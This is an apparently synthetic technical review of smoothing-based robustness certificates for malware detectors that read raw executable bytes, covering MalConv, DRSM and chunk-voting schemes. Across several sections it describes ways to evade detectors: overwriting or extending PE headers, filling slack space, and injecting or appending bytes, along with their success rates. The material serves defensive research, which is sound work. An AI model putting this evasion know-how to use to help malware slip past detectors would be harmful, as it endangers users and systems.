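# Smoothing certificates for malware detectors that read raw executable bytes

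## Raw-byte malware detectors and what a robustness certificate promises

A malware detector sorts programs into malicious and benign. Static detectors examine the file without running it, so they can block malware before it executes. Most static detectors that use machine learning first reduce the file to features that an expert has chosen, such as its size, the library functions it imports and the properties of its sections. A raw-byte detector is a classifier, usually a neural network, that skips this step and labels an executable directly from its bytes.

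A Windows program contains many bytes that have no effect on what it does. An attacker can change these bytes, or add more, to make a raw-byte detector label malware as benign while the program runs as before. Testing a defense against existing attacks gives only limited evidence that it is secure, because stronger attacks tend to follow. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that researchers broke six of nine defenses accepted for a 2018 machine learning conference months before the conference opened.

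A robustness certificate is a proof, for one file, that no change within a stated set can alter the detector's label. Smoothing defenses obtain such proofs by labeling many partial copies of the file and taking a vote. How useful the proof is depends on which changes the set contains, and the changes an attacker can make depend on the file's layout.

### A Windows executable from first byte to last

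Windows stores programs and libraries in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file contains, in this order:

- a DOS header and a small DOS program (the stub), which survive for compatibility with old systems. The header opens with the letters MZ and ends with a pointer to the PE header;
- the PE header and the "optional" header, which every executable has in spite of the name. They record the processor type, the number of sections, the address where execution starts and the file alignment, a block size that all sections must respect;
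- the section table, which lists the name, size and file offset of each section;
- the sections: machine code (usually in a section named .text), data (.data and .rdata), icons and other resources (.rsrc);
- in some files an overlay, meaning extra bytes after the last section. The loader, the part of Windows that places a program in memory, ignores them.

Slack space is the padding at the end of a section. Microsoft's reference for the section table requires a section's size on disk and its position in the file to be multiples of the file alignment, and the content seldom fills the last block exactly. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, print the record of a small program whose .text section takes up 3,584 bytes on disk and 3,270 in memory, which leaves 314 bytes of slack.

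### How MalConv turns bytes into a score

Most smoothing schemes for malware use a network called MalConv as their base classifier, which labels each partial copy. Only the DOS header has a fixed place in a PE file. Pointers lead to the other contents, so these can be rearranged without changing what the program does. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, therefore designed MalConv to recognize an informative passage wherever it occurs.

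MalConv takes an input of fixed length, about 2 MB. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice of cutting longer files off at the limit and padding shorter ones with zeros. An embedding layer then replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training. Using the byte's numeric value directly would be misleading, because 0x41 can be the letter A in one place and part of a machine instruction in another, and 0x42 is not similar to it in any useful sense.

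The network next applies a convolution with 128 filters. Each filter covers 500 bytes at a time and moves forward in steps of 500, so an input of 2,000,000 bytes yields 4,000 numbers per filter. A second, parallel convolution produces values between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the two results, damping some responses and passing others. Global max pooling then keeps only the largest of the 4,000 numbers for each filter, without recording positions. Two final layers turn the 128 remaining numbers into a probability, and the network labels the file malicious if that probability is above 0.5.

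Raff and colleagues chose the maximum over the average because an informative feature may occur only once in a file, and averaging would dilute it. This choice also helps an attacker, because one 500-byte block of new content, anywhere in the input, can set a new maximum for any of the filters, replacing the value that came from the rest of the file. Overwriting can also remove the block that produced the original maximum.

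Inserting bytes causes even more disruption. If an attacker inserts 512 bytes near the front, everything after them shifts by 512 bytes, but the filters still read in steps of 500, so every later block starts 12 bytes away from its old position relative to the content. In a file near the 2 MB limit, some content also moves past the end of the input, where the network doesn't read it.

Much of the evidence that MalConv uses is near the front of the file. When Raff and colleagues traced the decisive blocks in 224 files, 58 to 61% of those blocks were in the PE header. Saha and colleagues attacked this part of the file with full knowledge of the network. They extended the DOS header, filled the added space with chosen bytes, and got 98% of the malware samples they tried past MalConv.

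Detectors that rely on expert features have performed better than those that read raw bytes. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv for ten days on the files behind their dataset and found it slightly less accurate than decision trees trained with default settings on expert features. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 detectors under identical conditions and ranked the same kind of decision-tree model first overall. MalConv matched it on test files from the training period but fell far behind on newer programs and under attack. Researchers are still developing raw-byte detectors. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, present MalwareFormer, a transformer that reached 98.35% accuracy from the first 50,000 bytes of each file, compared with 95.71% for a MalConv network given the same input.

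### Patches, appended bytes and injected content

A patch attack overwrites one contiguous stretch of existing bytes and leaves the file length unchanged. The DOS header is an obvious target because Windows needs only its letters MZ and its pointer to the PE header. An attacker can also overwrite slack space, but it is scattered over several sections, so filling all of it takes several patches.

An append attack adds bytes after the end of the file. These bytes become part of the overlay, so no header needs to change, and they cannot affect the program unless it reads its own file. MalConv reads only the first 2 MB of a file, so appending bytes to a file that already exceeds this limit does not change its output.

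An injection attack adds bytes inside the file and shifts everything after them. The new bytes can go into an enlarged DOS header, a gap between the headers and the first section, or whole new sections. Sections must still begin at multiples of the file alignment, so bytes injected ahead of them have to come in whole blocks (Ponte and colleagues used 4,096 bytes, the largest alignment among their samples). The attacker must also correct the offsets in the section table, so a real injection combines one large insertion with a few small overwritten fields elsewhere.

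Some published attacks fit none of these descriptions. They replace machine instructions with equivalent ones, or move pieces of code elsewhere and jump to them, which changes bytes throughout the code section. A guarantee that covers such attacks requires a measure of how much two files differ, wherever the differences are.

Two measures matter here. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two files of equal length differ. The edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the fewest single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into the other. A file of ten bytes is enough to show how far they can diverge. Suppose an attacker inserts the byte FF after the first position:

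| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | A0 | |
| After insertion | 10 | FF | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | A0 |

The edit distance is 1, but the Hamming distance is undefined because the lengths differ. If a detector reads exactly ten bytes, it drops the final A0, and the two inputs then have a Hamming distance of 9 out of a possible 10 and an edit distance of 2 (one insertion at the front and one deletion at the end). If the attacker had overwritten the 20 with FF instead, both distances would be 1.

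Inserting one byte into a real program shifts all the bytes after it, which changes the value at every later position except where neighboring bytes are equal, as in long runs of zeros. A guarantee for 128 bytes of Hamming distance covers 128 overwritten bytes in any positions but gives no protection against one inserted byte. A guarantee for 128 bytes of edit distance covers both, since every substitution also counts as an edit.

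Neither number is directly comparable to the size of a patch. Overwriting 10,000 neighboring bytes may produce a Hamming distance of 10,000, but the changes are all in one place, and a proof can use that. Certificates for patch attacks can therefore reach much larger sizes, but they guarantee less against attackers who spread their changes out.

### A vote over partial copies

Proving directly that a label cannot change would require running the detector on every file within the stated distance. Huang and colleagues calculate that this would take more than 10^308 runs for an edit distance of 128. Smoothing avoids this by working only with the original file.

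The smoothed classifier is the final detector. It makes many partial copies of the file, in each of which some of the bytes are missing or masked, has the base classifier label each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. In symbols, if f_b is the base classifier and z a partial copy of the file x, the share of votes for a label y is

p_y(x) = Pr[f_b(z) = y],

and the smoothed classifier picks the y with the largest share. Some schemes shift the balance between the two labels with a threshold, but the plain majority is the standard case.

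The proof uses the fact that two files differing in only a few bytes have many partial copies in common, those that omit the differing bytes. The base classifier gives identical copies identical labels, even if an attacker could easily fool it on other inputs. An attacker can therefore change only the votes on copies that include a differing byte. The proof does not depend on the base classifier's internals, so it works for MalConv or any other network.

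If the scheme has few partial copies, the defender can label them all, which makes the certificate deterministic. Suppose a detector cuts a file into 20 pieces and labels 15 malicious and 5 benign, a vote margin of 10. Each flipped vote lowers the margin by two. An attack that changes four pieces can flip at most four votes, which leaves the count at 11 to 9 and the file's label unchanged. Five flipped votes would produce a tie. This approach is called de-randomized smoothing, and DRSM, which takes a vote over fixed windows of the file, is one example.

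Other schemes choose at random which bytes to leave out. If each byte can be kept or left out independently, a ten-byte file has 1,024 partial copies, and each further byte doubles the number. A real program has too many copies to count all their votes, so the defender draws a sample and obtains a probabilistic certificate. RS-Del, for example, certifies edit distance by deleting bytes at random.

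In their experiments, Huang and colleagues draw 1,000 copies to choose the label, then 4,000 new ones to estimate that label's share of the vote. From the second sample they compute a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true share with probability at most α, and use it in place of the true share to calculate the certificate. If the bound is too low to support the predicted label, the procedure abstains. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − α.

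They set α to 0.05. This bounds the chance that an unlucky sample made the vote look more lopsided than it is, in which case the certificate may claim too much. It does not mean that one attack in twenty gets through. Across the 13,904 files of one of their test sets, up to about 695 certificates could on average rest on an unlucky sample. Many of these may still be true, since slightly overestimating the vote does not create an attack. Another limitation is that the certificate concerns the vote over all copies, while a deployed detector has to estimate that vote from a new sample each time a file arrives.

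To provide their guarantees, both kinds of smoothing require the base classifier to judge a file from part of its contents. In early experiments, Raff and colleagues trained on separate pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes, and accuracies of up to 95% fell to between 65 and 80% on new data. Most of an infected or malicious program consists of ordinary code, so a network that must call every piece malicious ends up memorizing the training files. A smoothing scheme needs partial copies that contain enough to judge the file by, yet are separate enough that a small change affects only some of them. Later designs differ mainly in how they balance these two requirements.

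### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a file x means that f(x') = f(x) for every x' in N(x), where f is the smoothed classifier and N(x) is the set of changed files that the certificate covers. Often N(x) contains every file within a certain number of byte edits of x, and the largest such number is the certified radius of x. This radius applies only to x, and another file may have a larger radius or none.

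N(x) usually includes many files that no attacker would want, because most random edits to a program break it and the certificate covers broken versions as well as working ones. Huang and colleagues accept this because precisely describing all files that behave like the original is infeasible. The extra files do not weaken the guarantee, but the certified radius might be larger if the proof could ignore files that do not run. A file without a certificate is not necessarily open to attack. The certificate does not apply to files outside N(x), which can include those produced by injection attacks that add megabytes.

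A certificate does not show that the label is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes malware for a benign program, a certificate on that file guarantees that the mistake will persist under small changes. A detector that labeled every file malicious would have a certificate of unlimited radius for each one, but it would be useless. Robustness figures therefore need to come with accuracy figures.

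Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test files that the detector labels correctly. Certified accuracy, at a stated attack size, is the share of test files that it labels correctly and certifies at that size. Suppose a detector labels 960 of 1,000 test files correctly and certifies 700 of those at 100 byte edits. Its clean accuracy is 96% and its certified accuracy at 100 edits is 70%. No attack of the stated kind and size, known or unknown, can push accuracy on these files below 70%, apart from the sampling error α where the certificates are probabilistic. The 260 files that are labeled correctly but not certified may or may not withstand such an attack.

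### The collections of executables behind the figures

Measuring these quantities requires a large set of labeled programs, but benign programs are hard to share because most are protected by copyright. VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines, sells bulk access to files but forbids customers from passing them on. Anderson and Roth therefore published features instead of files. Their EMBER dataset describes 1.1 million Windows programs, 800,000 of them labeled, and gives a hash for each, a fingerprint that others can use to look up the original file. Anderson and Roth acknowledge that the missing files rule out direct experiments with raw-byte detectors. *EMBER2024* (2025) is a newer benchmark that also uses the EMBER name.

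Researchers with the right access can rebuild most of EMBER. Ponte and colleagues recovered 87% of the labeled benign files through VirusTotal and all but eight of the 400,000 malicious ones. Other groups have assembled their own collections:

| Collection | Labeled files | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 800,000 | no engine on VirusTotal flagged them | more than 40 engines flagged them |
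| VTFeed | about 278,000 | no engine flagged them, from two weeks of uploads in 2020 | at least 40 engines flagged them, same two weeks |
| Sleipnir2 | about 69,500 | from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages | from VirusShare, a public malware archive |
| PACE | about 31,000 | from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET | from VirusShare, August 2022 |

Each dataset is biased in its own way. EMBER and VTFeed exclude every program on which the antivirus engines disagreed, which are the hard cases. Anderson and Roth themselves call EMBER relatively easy. Sleipnir2 takes its benign half from a single Windows installation. Raff and colleagues refused to train MalConv on data collected this way, because earlier work had found that models trained on it learned to recognize whether a program came from Microsoft instead of whether it was benign. Sleipnir2's 300 extra packages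 reduce that risk but don't eliminate it.

Saha and colleagues built PACE from varied sources because a lack of diverse benign programs can cause very high false alarm rates. They publish links and hashes for its benign files, so others can rebuild it while the links work. VTFeed is closed to the public, and even Huang and colleagues could not load it onto their computing cluster under its terms of use, so they ran most of their experiments on the smaller Sleipnir2.

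Accuracy figures from different studies are not directly comparable, as Raff and colleagues warned in 2017 and Ponte and colleagues still found in 2026. Without smoothing, MalConv's accuracy was 88.1% and 89.6% on the two test sets of Raff and colleagues, 98.61% in the study by Saha and colleagues, and 98.9% in the one by Huang and colleagues. The architecture was essentially the same each time, but the files, training and decision thresholds differed. The gap of about ten points is larger than the accuracy lost with many smoothing schemes, so the loss from smoothing has to be measured against an unsmoothed network from the same study.

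## DRSM: a vote over fixed windows of the file

DRSM (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv) is one of the two earliest certified defenses for malware detectors. Saha and colleagues developed it at about the same time as Huang and colleagues developed RS-Del. DRSM's method of voting over equal chunks of the file comes from image classification.

### From stickers on images to patches in files

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, wanted to protect image classifiers against an attacker who can change every pixel inside one small square, for example with a sticker on a stop sign. Their earlier defense against scattered changes classified an image from a few random pixels. It did badly against squares because each separately chosen pixel is another chance to hit the attacked area. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 attacked square, four random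 pixels include an attacked one 46% of the time. A randomly placed 2 × 2 block also contains four pixels but overlaps the square only 25% of the time.

Their best version keeps one vertical band of the image and hides the rest. Bands wrap around at the edge, so an image has only as many bands as columns, and the defender can classify all of them instead of sampling. If the band is s columns wide and the attacked square is m pixels wide, the two overlap in exactly m + s − 1 band positions.

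Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, are 32 pixels wide. With bands of 4 columns and a 5 × 5 square, the attacker can influence 8 of the 32 votes. Each flipped vote lowers the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 survives any such attack. Levine and Feizi certified 57.58% of test images this way, with a clean accuracy of 83.82%. The best earlier method had certified 30.3%, with 47.8% clean accuracy.

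Widening the band raises clean accuracy but eventually lowers certified accuracy, a trade-off that also arises in DRSM. On validation images, clean accuracy rose from 72.6% with one-column bands to 92.3% with eleven-column bands, because the network saw more of each image. Certified accuracy peaked at 58.1% with four columns and fell to 45.1% with eleven, because wide bands overlap the attacked square more often.

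A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) objected that both of the paper's theorems were "simple counting arguments". The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) agreed that the idea was not technically deep but expected it to apply in other areas. The counting argument assumes only that the attacker is confined to one region, so it carries over easily to a sequence of bytes.

### How DRSM labels a file

Saha and colleagues call the chunks windows and write DRSM-n for the version with n of them. The procedure has four steps:

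1. Fit the file to an input of 2 MB (2,097,152 bytes) by cutting off the excess or adding zeros at the end.
2. Divide the input into n equal chunks that do not overlap. In DRSM-8, each chunk is 256 KB long.
3. Have a MalConv network label each chunk as malicious or benign without seeing the others.
4. Return the label with more votes. A tie counts as malware.

DRSM differs from the image method mainly in using a fixed grid of chunks. Levine and Feizi placed a band at every possible position, which for a 2 MB file would mean about two million overlapping chunks and a run of the network for each.

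In training, every chunk gets the whole file's label. Saha and colleagues' published training script takes a chunk number as an argument, which suggests that each position has its own network. The network for the first chunk would then always receive the file's headers, while the one for the last chunk would receive only the ends of large files and a lot of padding.

### Counting the votes that a patch can reach

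Let w be the chunk size and p the length of the patch in bytes. A patch no longer than one chunk either fits inside a chunk or crosses one boundary, so it touches at most two. Every further w bytes can reach at most one more. The number of chunks that the patch touches is therefore at most

D = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. (The exact maximum is ⌈(p − 1)/w⌉ + 1, which Levine and Feizi give for bands on a fixed grid. It differs only when p is one more than a multiple of w, so the simpler formula gives away a single byte.)

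All other chunks contain the same bytes as before and cast the same votes. In the worst case, all D touched chunks had voted for the winning label and now vote for the other. If n_m chunks originally voted malicious and n_b voted benign, the count becomes n_m − D against n_b + D. Ties go to malware, so a malware verdict survives if

n_m − n_b ≥ 2D.

A benign verdict would not survive a tie, so it needs a vote margin strictly greater than 2D.

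If a malicious file fills the whole 2 MB and its 24 chunks vote 20 to 4 for malware, the margin of 16 allows D = 8 and therefore a patch seven chunks long. Each chunk has about 87,381 bytes, so the certificate covers any patch of up to about 611,000 bytes, or 29% of the input. Even if the attacker flips all eight votes, the count is 12 to 12 and the file is still classified as malware. A benign file with the same 20 to 4 majority is certified against a patch of only six chunks, about 524,000 bytes.

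The largest patch DRSM can certify is one chunk short of half the input, because a unanimous vote gives the largest possible margin, n, which allows D = n/2.

Under the formula, even the shortest patch has D = 2, so DRSM-4 would need a margin above 4 to certify a benign file. It has only four votes, so it can never certify one. It can certify malware only when all four chunks vote malicious.

### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

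Saha and colleagues started from a MalConv network that the security company Endgame had trained on EMBER, and retrained it on VTFeed and their own PACE collection. They used 70% of the files for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They tested only on PACE files, which were the most recent.

The choice of test files affects the results. A MalConv network trained only on EMBER and VTFeed reached 98.91% accuracy on VTFeed but mistook 12.22% of PACE's benign programs for malware. PACE is limited too, since all of its malware came from a single VirusShare archive, according to the published code's documentation.

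Saha and colleagues report certified accuracy for each value of D. The smallest value that they test, D = 2, corresponds to a patch as long as one chunk, which is 512 KB for DRSM-4 but only 85 KB for DRSM-24. The two best-known figures, 12.2% for DRSM-4 and 53.97% for DRSM-24, therefore describe attacks of very different sizes. Converting each patch size into the corresponding D allows a comparison at equal numbers of bytes:

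| Detector | Chunk size | Clean accuracy | Certified at D = 2 | Certified, 200 KB patch | Certified, 500 KB patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | none | 98.61% | none | none | none |
| DRSM-4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| DRSM-8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.85% | 18.85% |
| DRSM-12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.9% | 24.21% |
| DRSM-16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% | 31.79% | 17.01% |
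| DRSM-20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% | 47.13% | 21.81% |
| DRSM-24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.1% | 21.26% |

For patches of up to 80 KB, D is 2 in every version, so the D = 2 column compares the versions fairly, and certified accuracy rises with the number of chunks. This pattern breaks at 200 KB. DRSM-8 does better than DRSM-12 and DRSM-16 because a patch of that size still fits within one of its chunks. At 500 KB, DRSM-12 has the highest certified accuracy, and DRSM-24 leads DRSM-4 by only 9 points instead of 42.

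Saha and colleagues' detailed results support a certified accuracy of only 12 to 47% for a 200 KB patch, although their discussion gives 37 to 64%. They also list DRSM-4's 12.2% under a 200 KB budget, which understates the result because the same proof covers 512 KB.

The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on n. DRSM-4 loses 0.43 points against MalConv and DRSM-8 loses 0.82, which fits Saha and colleagues' description of a marginal drop. DRSM-24 loses 8.37 points, and its error rate of 9.76% is about seven times MalConv's 1.39%. They attribute the loss to the smaller chunks, which are less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable label. Equal voting may add to it, because the chunk with the informative headers gets only one of DRSM-24's 24 votes, the same as any other chunk.

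Saha and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the 9.76% error is missed malware and how much is false alarms. The two kinds of error have very different consequences in a deployed detector.

### Files too short to fill the input

The example of 20 votes to 4 assumed a file that fills all 2 MB. A 300 KB program fills only the first of DRSM-8's eight chunks and part of the second, so the other six contain only zeros. The label can depend on whether these six chunks vote.

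Saha and colleagues mention the problem among their limitations. They write that padding holds no useful information, that the model labels it at random in most cases, and that DRSM does not take it into consideration. Neither the paper nor the code's documentation explains this last point, which could mean that empty chunks abstain or that they vote like all the others.

If the empty chunks do vote, they cast the same six votes for every file of this length, malicious or benign, because a trained network returns the same label every time it receives the same zeros. The two real chunks decide the label if those six votes split evenly, but if four or more are malicious, DRSM-8 labels every such file malware. A certificate could then be correct even though it depends mostly on votes about padding.

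If the empty chunks abstain instead, the 300 KB file has only two votes, so its margin cannot reach the 4 required for a certificate at D = 2. Malware would have to occupy at least part of four chunks to receive any certificate, which means more than 768 KB in DRSM-8 but only more than 256 KB in DRSM-24. Part of the rise in certified accuracy with n might then come from more short files becoming eligible for a certificate.

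Levine and Feizi had the same problem with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits where a narrow band of an image is often all black. When they let the network abstain if it had no strong evidence for any label, the best certified accuracy on validation images rose from 22.2% to 53.2%.

### Nine attacks on 200 malware files

Saha and colleagues also attacked each detector directly, using samples of 200 malicious test files that the detector had labeled correctly. In most of these attacks, the attacker knows the networks and uses their gradients to choose the new bytes. The vote has no usable gradient, so the attacks on DRSM targeted the underlying networks.

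The table shows the percentage of files that each attack got past the detector. Every attack except GAMMA, in the last row, uses gradients or other knowledge of the networks. GAMMA only queries the detector and sees its outputs.

| Attack | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-12 | DRSM-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append 10 KB at the end | 82.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Fill slack space | 79.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1 | 1 |
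| Extend the DOS header | 98 | 72 | 78 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Change fields in the PE header | 26.5 | 10 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite part of the DOS header | 16.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Overwrite all of the DOS header that Windows ignores | 49.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Move code and jump to it (Disp) | 89.5 | 42 | 35.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Replace instructions with equivalents (IPR) | 18 | 9.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
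| Inject content from benign programs (GAMMA) | 24 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

DRSM did better than MalConv in every row. With 16 or more chunks, no attack succeeded on more than 5.5% of files. An earlier defense, a version of MalConv that allows no negative weights in its last layer, has a clean accuracy of 88.36%, lower than any version of DRSM. The attack on PE header fields still succeeded against it on 58.5% of files.

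Overwriting the DOS header can change only the first chunk's vote, and a tie still counts as malware. The 41.5% of files that got past DRSM-4 and DRSM-8 this way must therefore have started with a tie or a one-vote lead for malware.

Saha and colleagues suggest that header attacks do better against DRSM-8 than against DRSM-4 because the changed fields cover more chunks. This explanation is unlikely for ordinary programs, whose headers take up a few kilobytes and fit within the first 256 KB chunk.

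Disp and IPR change code throughout the file, so DRSM offers no proof against them. The likely reason for their low success, according to Saha and colleagues, is that the changes are spread over many chunks and have little effect on each. A certificate against scattered changes is possible in principle. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, add up the chunk counts of several patches:

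D = (⌈p₁/w⌉ + 1) + (⌈p₂/w⌉ + 1) + …

Even a tiny patch adds 2 to the sum, so it grows quickly. Seven small patches give D = 14 and require a margin of 28, which is more than DRSM-24 can reach even with a unanimous vote. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a similar objection to Levine and Feizi's method for medical images, where artifacts can spread over several regions.

The low success rates at n = 16 and above deserve some caution. The append attack added only 10 KB, about an eighth of the smallest chunk, and an attacker can append far more without harming the program. Saha and colleagues consider it difficult but feasible for an attacker who knows the chunk size to find changeable bytes in every chunk, but they did not test this attack. Without separate figures for false alarms, we also can't tell whether the versions with many chunks resist evasion partly because they label more files as malware.

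### Why the proof does not cover inserted bytes

The proof requires every chunk outside the patch to stay unchanged. Overwriting bytes meets this condition, and so does appending them, even though it makes the file longer. If the file is shorter than 2 MB, the appended bytes replace zeros that DRSM would have added as padding, so the attack is equivalent to a patch on the padding. The count also holds if empty chunks abstain, because turning an abstention into a benign vote reduces the margin by one vote instead of two.

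Insertion is different because it shifts the content while the chunk boundaries stay at fixed offsets. If an attacker inserts 512 bytes near the front of a full 2 MB file, all 24 chunks of DRSM-24 change. The true D is then 24, whatever the length of the insertion. The proof would require a margin of 48, but 24 votes can give a margin of at most 24. The guarantee can hold only if the insertion comes late enough to leave most chunks unchanged.

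The fixed input length gives the attacker a second advantage. If the attacker inserts nearly 2 MB at the front of the file, almost none of the original content after that point would reach the detector and count toward the vote.

Saha and colleagues nevertheless include inserted bytes in their threat model, as long as the bytes are contiguous. In their 2023 preprint, they classed the attack that extends the DOS header as fully aligned with this model. In the final version's appendix, they call it only partly aligned, because the extension can affect other chunks. They did not change the formula for D.

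This attack was also the most successful, succeeding on 72% of files against DRSM-4 and 78% against DRSM-8. It may not have broken any certificates, though. If the test set is split evenly between malware and benign files, as PACE is, DRSM-4 certifies about a quarter of the malware at D = 2. The attack failed on 28% of its sample, so all its successes could have been on uncertified files. Even so, a DRSM certificate gives no assurance against this attack, however large the vote margin.

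Saha and colleagues suspect that the success rates are high because the extension shifts later chunks. But it also shifts every later chunk in DRSM-24, where it succeeded on only 1% of files. Shifting alone therefore seems to flip few votes, and the small number of votes in DRSM-4 and DRSM-8 may matter more. Saha and colleagues propose dividing the file by its sections and training a separate classifier for each, so that a longer header would leave the other sections' votes unchanged. Gibert and colleagues keep equal chunks but pad the headers and every section to a whole number of chunks, which confines inserted bytes to chunks of their own.

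## Chunk voting with aligned sections: patches, appended bytes and injected content

DRSM cuts every input into the same number of chunks, so its chunks are large and a short file leaves most of them empty. *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) instead fixes the chunk size, lets the number of chunks grow with the file, and certifies robustness to patch and append attacks. The 2024 version by Gibert and colleagues also pads the headers and sections to fill whole chunks, which extends the certificate to injected content.

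### Many small chunks of equal size

The chunk size, z, is 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes. In each pass over the training data, the network receives one chunk per file, starting at a random position, together with the whole file's label. Levine and Feizi blank out the hidden part of an image, but Gibert and colleagues delete the rest of the file, so the network's input is only z bytes long and contains no placeholder values.

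To label a file, the detector starts at the first byte and cuts the file into chunks of z bytes that do not overlap, padding the last one if necessary. A file of L bytes yields

N = ⌈L/z⌉

chunks. The same network labels all of them, and the vote works as in DRSM, with ties counting as malware.

A 300 KB program fills one chunk of DRSM-8 and part of another, but at z = 512 it has 600 chunks, all containing real content. A 1 MB file has 2,048 chunks. The method also needs no maximum input length, so an attacker cannot push content past a cutoff by inserting bytes ahead of it.

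Such small chunks contain little evidence. Each MalConv filter covers 500 bytes, so a network that keeps this width has only one filter position in a 512-byte chunk, and max pooling receives only one value per filter. Gibert and colleagues found that accuracy is lower on single chunks, but that voting recovers most of the loss. With MalConv at z = 512, the full detector's clean accuracy is 96.06%.

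An analyst can also plot the chunk scores as a map of the file. Gibert and colleagues show such maps for two malware families, AutoInject and GandCrab, and the maps of files from the same family look alike. However, the training labels apply to whole files and do not identify harmful chunks. A high score therefore marks content that is typical of malicious files but may not be malicious code itself.

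Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, tried chunks whose size is a percentage of the file's length. One variant picks chunks at random positions, and the other takes them in order from start to end. In the ordered variant, 20 chunks of 5% cover the file exactly once, while 100 chunks of that size overlap their neighbors by 80%. Accuracy on validation files rose from about 87% with 1% chunks to almost 96% with 5% chunks, and the two variants differed by less than half a percentage point.

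These variants have no certificate. Appended bytes make the file longer, which changes the chunk size and therefore the content of nearly every chunk, so any vote could change. A patch leaves the length unchanged, so for chunks taken in order, one could count the affected votes as DRSM does. But with an overlap of 80%, each byte belongs to about five chunks, so even a tiny patch could change about five votes.

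### The margin for overwritten bytes and for added bytes

Gibert and colleagues prove two theorems for chunks of fixed size. Theorem 1 covers patches and is DRSM's rule with z as the chunk size: D = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1, and a malware verdict needs a margin of at least 2D. Theorem 2 covers p added bytes. It uses the same D but requires only half the margin:

n_m − n_b ≥ D,

where n_m and n_b are again the malicious and benign votes. In both theorems, a benign verdict needs one vote more.

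Added bytes lower the margin less than changed bytes do because they leave the old votes in place. A new chunk can at most add a benign vote, which lowers the margin by one, whereas flipping an existing vote lowers it by two.

A 30 KB attack on the 300 KB program, which has 600 chunks, is 60 chunks long, so D = 61. To certify the program against a patch of this size, the detector needs a margin of 122 votes, such as 361 to 239. Against 30 KB of added content, a vote of 331 to 269 is enough.

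The D values of separate changes add up, so DRSM-24 can certify at most six small patches. At z = 512, a 1 MB file has enough votes to certify 512 such patches, because a unanimous vote allows D = 1,024. Smaller chunks also reduce what an attacker gains by splitting up a payload. At z = 512, 50,000 added bytes have a D of 99 in one piece and 110 in ten equal pieces. At z = 4,096, the same split raises D from 14 to 30.

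### Padding the headers and sections to whole chunks

Theorem 2 assumes that the old chunks keep their content, so injected bytes must not shift that content relative to the chunk boundaries. The detector therefore first finds the headers and sections and pads each with zeros at the end until its length is a multiple of z. Every section then starts a new chunk.

Suppose z is 4,096 and a program has 1,024 bytes of headers, 6,144 bytes of code and 1,536 bytes of data. Padding turns these into one, two and one chunks. If the attacker injects a 512-byte section between the code and the data, padding gives it its own chunk, which brings the total to five. The data chunk moves back one place, but its vote stays the same because its bytes haven't changed and the vote ignores chunk order. Without padding, the 512 bytes would have moved the data relative to the chunk boundaries and could have changed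 the votes of the chunks containing it.

At z = 512, padding usually changes nothing. The usual file alignment is also 512 bytes, so sections already start and end on chunk boundaries, and content injected ahead of them has to come in whole 512-byte blocks. Padding matters mainly for the three larger chunk sizes.

### Theorem 2 checked on a small file

The proof of Theorem 2 in the appendix has a gap. It bounds the change in each label's vote count by D, then follows the proof of Theorem 1 with D in place of 2D. But if the malicious count could fall by D while the benign count rose by D, the margin would fall by 2D. The smaller requirement is justified only if the old malware votes cannot change, and without alignment one of them can.

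Suppose z is 512 and a 1,280-byte file has three chunks, all of which vote malicious. The third chunk contains only 256 bytes of the file. An attacker appends 1,024 bytes, so D = 2 + 1 = 3. The margin is also 3, so the condition of Theorem 2 holds and the file should be safe.

The longer file has 2,304 bytes and five chunks. The first two are unchanged. The third contains 256 original bytes and 256 of the attacker's, and the last two contain only the attacker's bytes. The attacker controls three of the five votes and can win, even though the theorem certified the file.

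The margin fell by four in this example, two for the flipped vote and one for each new chunk. In general, appending p bytes to an unaligned file can lower the margin by ⌈p/z⌉ + 2, which is D + 1, so the stated condition is one vote too weak. Requiring a margin of D + 1 would fix this, but the certified payloads would be one chunk shorter.

With alignment, the detector pads the original content to 1,536 bytes, so the appended bytes start a new chunk and the detector still labels the file malware, by 3 votes to 2. The margin falls by only ⌈p/z⌉, which leaves one vote more than Theorem 2 requires.

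### Existing overlays and edited headers

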